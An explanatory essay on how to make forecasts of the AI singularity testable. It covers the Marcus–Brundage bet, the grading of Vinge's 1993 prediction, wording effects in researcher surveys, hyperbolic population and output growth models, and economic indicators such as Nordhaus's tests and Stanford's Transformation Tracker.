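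Marcus concluded that the claim was false "no matter how you slice it", which goes slightly too far. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that AI was slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but added that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. If the singularity is defined that weakly, it may well have begun, but the claim then implies so little that there is hardly anything to dispute.

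Altman's version is also hard to test because it does not happen at a particular moment. He said no single event marked the tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Kurzweil, by contrast, expects an unmistakable break. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the change is gradual and daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

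A forecast of radical change can be tested if people choose beforehand a quantity to measure and the value it must reach. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people would be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. An exponential curve grows by the same factor every year, so it looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Seth's argument is a good reason not to treat the feeling of being at a turning point as evidence of one. But a quantity on such a curve still passes any given value on a particular day, and people can apply the test in hindsight if they already have the rule. The economists who date American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

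The dispute resumed in November, after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture in mathematics. Musk responded that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Both men cited true facts, but each had picked his test after seeing the results.

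### Six decisions to make in advance

To avoid this, the two sides need to settle six things before the evidence comes in:

1. Which stage of change does the claim concern?
2. What will people measure?
3. How high must the measurement be?
4. By what calendar date?
5. Who decides?
6. What would count against the claim before that date?

Sarma and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, distinguish three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment means that people use the capability in common products or ways of working. Social transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

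AI researchers usually forecast capability, and economists usually forecast transformation. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay between stages can be long, as when American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The delay may be much shorter for software, because ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months and capable systems might help spread themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are evidence about capability, but the transformation claim concerns the last stage and needs different evidence.

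Definitions of AGI differ in what has to be measured. Sarma and colleagues describe one that divides human thinking into ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts psychological tests to each. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Under another definition, the test is whether machines have made the economy grow ten times faster, regardless of how they score on tests of ability. In policy exercises in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on which definition of AGI they used and how much time they thought they had.

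A forecaster also needs to write down the conditions of measurement. ARC-AGI tests whether a system can teach itself new skills. Live Science reported that the best model scored 30.2% on 24 July 2026, while people generally score close to 100%. Someone who bets on a score of 90% needs to say which version of the test counts and whether a system's makers may adapt the setup to the test.

One forecast by Musk meets some of these requirements. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) reports that he said on 31 August that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of the following year. The date is clear, and so is the scope, since he excluded work that involves shaping matter. Taken literally, "anything" means that a single digital task at which people still do better would refute the forecast. But Musk did not say how to measure superhuman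 performance, and a critic could search for an exception indefinitely. A list of tasks drawn up now would be fairer to both sides.

The choice of judge can change what a question is about. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reported in July that traders on the betting site Polymarket gave an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI could settle that question with a press release, whatever its machines could do, so the 11% is a forecast of the company's behaviour.

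The sixth decision matters most for distant dates. If someone predicts transformation by 2060 but will not say what to expect by 2035, nobody can check the forecast for decades. Doubters can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

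### Ten tasks for 2027

Marcus had already helped write a test that meets most of these requirements. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, at three levels of difficulty.

- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
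- Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four would stretch the most able people: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

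Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Even if they can do all six of the easier tasks, they must also do two of the hardest four. Both men agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They will choose the judges together, and the judges may take months to decide.

The judges decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has done it. This protects Brundage if a task has no commercial use, but the judges may have to rule on something nobody has tried.

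Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. Anyone who thought Brundage's chance was lower would gladly take Marcus's side, so the odds are weak evidence of what Marcus believes. Each also promised to donate the same sum to a charity of his own choice if he won, so the stakes are a weaker sign of confidence than in an ordinary bet.

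Even these careful terms had to be revised. The mathematics task originally covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, relying on results already in computer-checked libraries or reachable with a limited amount of extra reading. The system must succeed on all 20. Marcus and Brundage said they would announce the limit on extra reading later.

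By Marcus's own count in the summer of 2026, AI could do no more than two of the ten tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later and may affect the task about discoveries. That task requires "little or no human involvement", so the judges would have to find out how much Alpöge contributed. They would also have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science.

Marcus used the list in 2026 as examples of what AI "as good or better than the best human" should be able to do, and Live Science described it similarly. Only the last four tasks come close to that standard. All ten also concern capability, so neither a win nor a loss for Brundage will show whether society has changed.

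### Grading Vinge

The verdict on a forecast can depend heavily on which sentence someone grades. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the body, he predicted that such an intelligence would itself be created within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened "before 2005 or after 2030".

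| What Vinge wrote in 1993 | What would make it right | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| We will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | The means exist by 2023 | Failed, unless "means" includes methods that still needed development |
| Greater-than-human intelligence will be created during the next thirty years | Such an intelligence exists by 2023 | Failed |
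| He would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030 | It happens between those dates | Right about the years before 2005, otherwise open |
| The human era will end shortly after we have the means | No date given | Cannot be graded |

*Vernor Vinge*, an entry in the Boys Who Cried AI archive of failed predictions, gives 2023 as the predicted arrival date and marks the forecast as incorrect because that year passed without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era. The entry quotes only Vinge's abstract. It treats "the means to create" as "the creation of", and it counts the survival of the human era against him although he gave no date for its end.

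Vinge said he added the later range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and he wanted to avoid a date that depended on when someone read the essay. He left the abstract out of a magazine version of the essay but kept the range. The range is his most specific statement, and he offered it as a clarification, so a fair grader would record that he missed 2023 and leave the main forecast open until the end of 2030.

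A scorer still has to assign a probability to "surprised." Suppose Vinge meant a 10% chance of an arrival outside the range, and so a 90% chance of one inside it. If nothing arrives by 2030, his Brier score on the question will be 0.81. If he meant a 30% chance of an arrival outside the range, the score will be 0.49.

Vinge also predicted that, if no singularity was coming, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The clock speed of processors did largely stop rising around 2005, mainly because faster chips ran too hot, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Vinge deserves credit for naming a sign of failure, but he did not say which measure of hardware he meant, so his critics can point to clock speed and his defenders to transistor counts.

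A grader should also work from the forecaster's own words. The Indian Express reports that in a 2025 essay Altman predicted AI systems capable of novel scientific insights by 2026 and said that robots doing physical tasks would be commonplace by 2027. Altman wrote that such systems would "likely" arrive in 2026 and that such robots "may" arrive in 2027. The forecast about insights has come true on either wording. At the end of 2027, the forecast about robots could easily be true in Altman's wording but false in the newspaper's.

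### How wording moves the surveys

Surveys of AI researchers show the same problem on a larger scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

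The 69-year difference is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all occupations also requires deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption, so at least part of the gap must come from how the questions were framed.

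A later round gave a similar result. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, questioned researchers in December 2024 and published their answers in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. There was still a gap of 56 years, which the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain. The largest change in the date for every task between successive rounds was 12 years, from 2059 to 2047. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore changed the answer more than four times as much as any news about AI had.

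Smaller differences in wording matter too, such as whether an interviewer asks in which year the chance will reach 50% or asks for the chance by a particular year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes of framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. They also use the term "high-level machine intelligence" both for machines that outperform people at every task and, by a much lower standard, for machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

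Even when a forecasting question is worded carefully, careless reporting can change the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. It first published the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, then corrected the wording after a critic objected (comment on *Introducing LEAP*). Similarly, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is easy to misquote as a 10% chance of extinction.

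A precise question can test less than the original claim. Forecasting platforms need questions that somebody can settle, so they replace "AGI" with a list of achievements. Sarma and colleagues say that the median forecast on the platform Metaculus in early 2026 was about 2033, for a target that is easier to reach than AGI as many people define it. They think that narrower targets probably make the dates on such platforms earlier than those in surveys.

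### Claims with no deadline

Nothing could ever refute the claim "Machines will transform society some day." One transformation would prove it right, but if nothing has happened by 2100, or by 3000, a believer can say that it is still to come. A single transformation would refute "Machines will never transform society," but no number of years without one could prove it. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so he regarded claims that something exists somewhere, at some time, as untestable.

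Adding a date makes a forecast testable. A forecaster who doesn't want to name a single year can give a yearly probability instead. For example, someone who puts the chance at 5% a year, and expects it to stay there, is committed to a 64% chance within twenty years, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects that its members rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the disaster, so their theory appears unfalsifiable. Several of them seem to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world halts development. Barnett, who puts it below 20%, argues that anyone whose model is good enough to justify such high confidence should be able to use it to predict something sooner.

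Yudkowsky answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps towards them, as in his chess example. Radioactive decay is a clearer example. Nobody can predict when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

Critics of MIRI reply that forecasts of this kind come from theories that have passed many other tests. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month, and a climate model that covers 2100 also gives figures for 2040. A theory should usually predict some of what happens along the way, though it need not predict all of it. Barnett also rejects the chess comparison, partly because it assumes a contest between just two sides.

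Some defenders point out that birds showed people flight was possible centuries before anyone could have predicted the design of an aeroplane. This is a fair defence of the view, which Barnett accepts, that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but it does little to support a figure above 80% for this century.

Other defenders say that the danger may give no visible warning until it is too late to act. That could be true, but it limits what they can claim as evidence. An observation can raise their confidence only if its absence would lower it. If they treat the break-in at Hugging Face as support for their view, they must also treat a long period without such incidents as counting against it, at least slightly, though not as refuting it.

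Barnett's objection also applies to people who deny the danger. "AI will not destroy humanity this century" cannot be shown to be true before 2101, and if it is false, nobody will survive to confirm that. The lack of a test is also no reason to think a claim is false, because the opposite claim usually lacks one too. The objection is strongest against people who are very confident and offer nothing to check, whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 95% or at 0.1%. Either side could answer it by writing down events that it expects in the next few years and the other side does not.

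### Rewriting a slogan

"Life will be unrecognisable by 2035" gives a date but nothing else that would let it be tested. It also combines the transformation claim with the unpredictability claim. The four statements below separate these claims, using thresholds invented for illustration.

1. *Capability.* By 31 December 2035, an AI system does at least as well as experienced freelancers on 95% of 500 jobs that people can do entirely at a computer. A testing organisation that both sides have approved draws the jobs at random from paid contracts, and clients compare the results without knowing who did the work. A score below 50% at the end of 2030 counts against the statement.
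2. *Deployment.* During 2035, vehicles without a human driver cover more than half the distance driven on public roads in the United States. Federal statistics decide or, if there are none, a transport institute that both sides name now. A share below 5% in 2030 counts against it.
3. *Social transformation.* In 2035, people in the United States spend less than half as much time in paid work, on average, as they did in 2024. The American Time Use Survey, in which the government asks people how they spent the previous day, decides. A fall of less than 10% by 2030 counts against it.
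4. *Unpredictability.* In early 2027, 100 well-informed people give probabilities for 200 yes-or-no questions about daily life in 2035. The statement is true if their average Brier score is 0.25 or worse, which is no better than answering 50% every time. A panel chosen by both sides settles the answers. A score below 0.15 on a similar set of questions for 2030 counts against it.

Any of the first three can happen without the others. Machines might be able to do nearly all computer work while laws, habits or customers' wishes keep people employed. Paid work might also fall by half because of a depression, so anyone crediting machine intelligence for the fall would have to add a test of its cause.

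The fourth statement depends heavily on who writes the questions. Forecasters would score well if most questions were easy, such as whether people will still eat breakfast, so each side should write half. Some questions might no longer make sense by 2035. For example, a question about population would stop making sense if minds could merge. The two sides could agree to count the statement as true if this happens to more than a third of the questions, whatever the score on the rest.

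They would also have to agree which combination of statements makes the original slogan true. One reasonable rule requires the statement about paid work and at least one other, because people would probably still recognise a life built around the same working day. Someone who thinks all four miss what "unrecognisable" means can propose a different set, but has to do so before 2035.

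## Testing growth curves that run to infinity

Some forecasters date a radical change by fitting a formula to thousands of years of figures for world population or output and finding when it reaches infinity. Such a forecast is unusually easy to test, because the formula also gives a figure for every year before then.

### How growth reaches infinity by a date

Exponential growth stays finite at every date. If a quantity N grows by a fixed percentage r each year, then dN/dt = rN and N = N₀e^(rt). At 2% a year, N doubles about every 35 years for as long as the growth lasts.

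Now suppose the percentage itself rises in proportion to N, so that a population twice as large grows at twice the rate:

dN/dt = kN²

To solve this, look at 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −k, so 1/N falls by the same amount every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, T. Before then 1/N = k(T − t), and so

N = 1/(k(T − t))

which is infinite at T. This is hyperbolic growth. The growth rate at any moment is kN, or 1/(T − t), which means 1% a year when 100 years remain and 10% a year when 10 remain. N doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With 100 years to go, the doublings take 50 years, 25, 12.5 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into the century.

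The growth rate need not rise in proportion to size. In the general form, dN/dt = sN^(1+B), B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and any B above 0 leads to infinity in finite time. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes the economist Robert Solow's joke about the difference between saying that a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and saying that "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas."

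### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with a doomsday date in its title. They reasoned that most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and act together against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

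N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The date 2026.87 falls on Friday, 13 November 2026, which is one reason Roodman thinks they were joking. But the curve did fit the data, with a typical error of about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own day, could have found the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

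Anyone can check the formula with a calculator. In 1975, 51.87 years remained until the date when it reaches infinity. Raising 51.87 to the power 0.99 gives 49.9, and dividing 179 billion by 49.9 gives 3.6 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | More than three times too high |

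For decades this was a good forecast. It did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but IBTimes UK says it began to fall short in about 1993. On current estimates, the formula overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s.

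The formula's failure was visible earlier in the growth rate than in the population totals. The formula requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until it reaches infinity, which is 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% by 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since fallen by half. So from 1980 at the latest, the population was growing more slowly than the formula required. But it was already above the formula's figure, so the totals alone did not show the problem for about 15 years.

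Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) gives the world average as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation he cites is that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the average at 2.3 births per woman. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, a 2026 study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimates it at no more than 2.19, just below the 2.20 needed to keep the population stable.

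The 1960 article forecast that the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and it recommended cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the forecast's condition was not met. The article also gave a margin of 5.5 years on the date, but moving T to the end of that margin and leaving the other constants alone still gives 15 billion people for 2020, which is too high.

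UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describes the curve as exponential, but exponential growth would not have taken the population to infinity. If the population had grown exponentially from 1968 at that year's record rate, there would now be about 12 billion people.

### Why a good fit was weak evidence about the end

Most of the 24 estimates could do little to fix the date of doomsday. For the year 1000, a doomsday in 2027 is 1,027 years away and one in 2100 is 1,100 years away. Curves with these two dates and otherwise the same constants therefore differ by only about 7% in the year 1000. Historians do not know medieval populations nearly that precisely. Roodman uses margins of 25% either way for 1700 and 75% for the year 1. Only the last few estimates could do much to fix the date, and they came from a period when growth was unusually fast.

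Other curves also fit the same data. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* offers an app in which readers can move doomsday to about 2100, change the exponent to 1.17, and still get a reasonable fit by eye. That curve implies growth of only 0.8% in 1958, less than half the true rate, but the error is hard to see on a graph that covers two thousand years. A companion post, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit to growth and also fits the data. Its author already knew that growth had slowed, but even in 1960 a curve with a limit could have matched the past about as well as one without, because the two diverge only when the limit starts to slow growth.

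### More people, more ideas

A curve deserves more trust if there is a reason for its shape. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave one, which in its simplest form goes as follows:

1. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
2. Before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. Population therefore grew in step with technology.
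3. The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size, which gives dN/dt = kN².

Roodman reports that Kremer fitted an equation of this kind to population figures going back a million years and found a B between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the data. Kremer also tested the proposed mechanism, that more people have more ideas, without relying on the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another, and the larger regions had advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, as the mechanism predicts. This is useful evidence, but it comes from only a handful of regions.

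The second step is the one that later failed. Once richer parents began to have fewer children, more output no longer produced more people.

In 2000 Robin Hanson, also an economist, proposed a different curve, describing two million years of world output as a sequence of three exponential modes based on hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, output grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and a further hundredfold speed-up would make it double about every ten weeks. Hanson himself estimated a doubling time of days or weeks, and thought a new mode might well begin within a century. His forecast rests on only two past transitions, so the size and timing of a third are very uncertain. Still, someone can reject the smooth hyperbola and expect an enormous acceleration.

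### A model with randomness in it

David Roodman built the most careful of these models while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He used world output instead of population, from 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion) to 2019 ($74 trillion). The growth rate in his equation depends on a power of output, plus a constant, plus a random shock at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention can delay or hasten all later growth.

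His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5 times. He ran the fitted model forward from 2019 thousands of times, and half of the runs reached infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity avoidable, but in the model the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He calculated that figure on the assumption that the equation has the right form, so it is almost no help in judging whether the equation is wrong.

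Roodman then tested the model by fitting it only to figures up to 1700 and simulating output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for later dates, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, while the four most recent figures, from 1990 on, were all at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. So the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated it in recent decades. The recent error matters more for the forecast date. Starting the simulations from the average growth of the past twenty years, about 3.5%, moves the median date at which growth reaches 30% a year from 2043 to about 2075.

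Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. Inventions take time to spread, and even a short delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, output rose sharply and then collapsed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports similar faster-than-exponential curves in share indices, including the Dow Jones, which nobody expects to reach infinity either. Roodman concludes that growth that feeds on itself is unstable and could bring a boom, a collapse or some mixture of the two.

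### Ancient data and rival curves

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that there was ever a hyperbolic trend to extend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The most widely used population history is frank about its methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

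A relatively small error in one population estimate can make a slowdown look like acceleration. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 200 million in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500, average growth rose from 0.039% a year in the first period to 0.054% in the second. If there were actually 300 million people in the year 1, growth fell from 0.043% to 0.027%.

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that a single shift from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He also thinks Kremer's model probably exaggerates innovation's role in growth before modern times. If he is right, the past contains only one big jump, and we can't use it to predict when another will come.

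The comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* include two good replies. Roodman points out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to output (an exponent B of 1), whereas any B above 0 makes output reach infinity in finite time. He adds that nobody can say which curve fits better without first stating what kind of errors to expect, because any curve fits if the errors can be anything. Another commenter concedes that the figures for the year 1 are too poor to use, but objects that a series of separate exponentials fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better.

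Neither reply makes the ancient figures more reliable. Roodman grants that growth may have come in episodes, and that they may all be in the past. Holden Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating curve to argue that this century could be the most important in history, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems about right, since there is strong evidence that growth can change greatly but only weak evidence that it follows a particular curve.

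### Machines in place of births

Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly steady rate for 150 years, which is a challenge for forecasts of acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that falling fertility can explain the steady rate. For most of history, a richer world could support more people, who had more ideas, and their ideas raised output further. This feedback ended when births stopped responding to output. Machines that could do research might restore it, since a richer world can build more machines. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean world output growing by more than 30% a year.

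In Roodman's equations, whether growth runs away can depend on whether population responds to output. One exponent sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. American data for 1930–2015 suggest a value of about −3, at which each doubling of technology means the next improvement of the same size takes eight times the resources. In his illustrative version, population responds to output, and steady growth is unstable at any exponent above −9, so a value of −3 does not prevent a runaway. If population instead grows at a fixed rate and the other settings stay the same, the threshold is about −1.5, so at −3 growth settles down.

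If machines could replace people in all their work, output could again buy labour, and the first threshold would apply again. But if some essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold back everything else. People might also refuse to hand over certain work, or machine research might run into diminishing returns faster than human research did. The reply to Garfinkel is therefore a conditional forecast that growth could accelerate sharply if machines can do nearly all research and production. It gives no date, and a curve fitted to centuries when the feedback loop depended on births cannot show when machines will restart it. The date has to come from evidence about machines.

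### Five checks for any such curve

1. **Change the data.** Shift the oldest figures by their margin of error and fit the curve again. When Roodman lowered his, by more than half for the earliest, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he raised them it moved to 2043. He moved all the old figures in the same direction, however, and Garfinkel's worry is about separate errors that change the shape. Choosing different stretches of data gave dates from 2041 to 2060.
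2. **Fit a rival.** Try at least one curve that levels off and one that jumps once. Count the adjustable numbers in each, and decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable.
3. **Hold back the latest data.** Fit the curve to figures that stop twenty years ago and see whether the date has moved. With data up to 2000, Roodman's model gave a median date of 2031. With data up to 2019, it gave 2047. In nineteen years the explosion had come only three years closer.
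4. **Find the mechanism and see whether it still works.** Each link needs its own evidence. For population, the link from output to births had already weakened while the totals still matched the curve.
5. **Work out what would break the curve soon.** On a simple hyperbola, the number of years left is 1 divided by the growth rate. World population growth of 2.1% in 1968 pointed to infinity in 2016, and growth of about 1% in 2020 pointed to about 2120. A date that recedes like this is a sign that growth is not hyperbolic. For Roodman's model, the number of years left is 1 divided by B times the growth rate. If infinity is due in 2047, world output should be growing by nearly 9% a year in 2026 and about 15% a year by 2035.

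## Looking for signs in economic data

If machine intelligence is going to multiply economic growth, some economic figures should probably start to change first. An evaluator can choose those figures in advance and check them every year, without relying on a curve fitted to data from ancient history. The Yale economist William Nordhaus made an early attempt at this, which others still build on, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year and asked which changes would come before it.

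### When cheap computing makes everything grow

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet overall economic growth did not accelerate sharply. Nordhaus attributes this to the fact that electronic output cannot replace goods such as food, and that producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect of cheap computing therefore depends on how easily producers can substitute information capital, such as computers and software, for other inputs.

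The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labour with computing. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms increase the computing they use per worker. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 3.2 times as much computing per worker, and their spending on it relative to wages falls to about a third of its earlier level. With an elasticity of 1.25, they use about 18 times as much, and their relative spending rises by nearly 80%.

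Growth depends on that spending because, in a competitive economy,

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of national income. If the elasticity stays below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output ends up growing only as fast as the labour force, however good the computers become. At exactly 1, α stays the same and growth settles at a steady rate. Above 1, α rises towards 100%. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more and better information capital, and the growth rate rises without limit. (Output is still finite at every date, unlike on the hyperbolic curves.)

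Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of income was falling towards zero. Growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes, as Robin Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, so steady technical progress does not rule out explosive economic growth.

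### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus drew six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. Two were positive, because capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. The actual share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take twenty years. The other four tests were negative or unclear, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

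He also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods with fast-falling prices, which would raise growth without making it explode. Across 89 categories since 1929, spending had shifted slightly away from those goods.

His projection to 2100 assumes that capital's share will keep rising in a straight line, although the dispute is about whether such trends will speed up. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that his data were short-term and fairly limited, and that his model made strong assumptions about how technology would change. His result is good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2015, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

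In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a regularly updated successor, the Takeoff Tracker, which it soon renamed the *Transformation Tracker*. The lab uses it to look for evidence for the transformation claim and has kept three of Nordhaus's indicators.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found | Does the Tracker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 | No, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
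| Rising productivity growth | No: 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s | Yes |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No: capital had fallen slightly relative to output | No, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Rising information share of capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominance | Yes |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | No sign of it up to 2014 | No, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

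Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford researchers agree that this might happen early on, but they expect each unit of capital to produce more and more later, so the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall. An evaluator who does not know which way the ratio should move cannot use it as a test.

### How the Tracker defines "no change"

The Tracker follows 12 series. For each one, the researchers estimate what the figures would look like if nothing had changed, in four steps:

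1. They fit a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how far the series strays from the line and how long it stays away.
2. They use this model to generate an artificial history, fit the model again to that history, and repeat the process many times. This allows for the chance that the original trend line was slightly wrong.
3. From each refitted model they simulate the years after 2019, holding the trend flat at its 2010 level.
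4. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

On 1 July 2026 the readings were as follows.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
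| Mild (4) | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, in output per hour and in total factor productivity; growth in energy use; two measures of how much of the price of a product goes to capital at every stage of its supply chain |
| Contradictory (0) | None |

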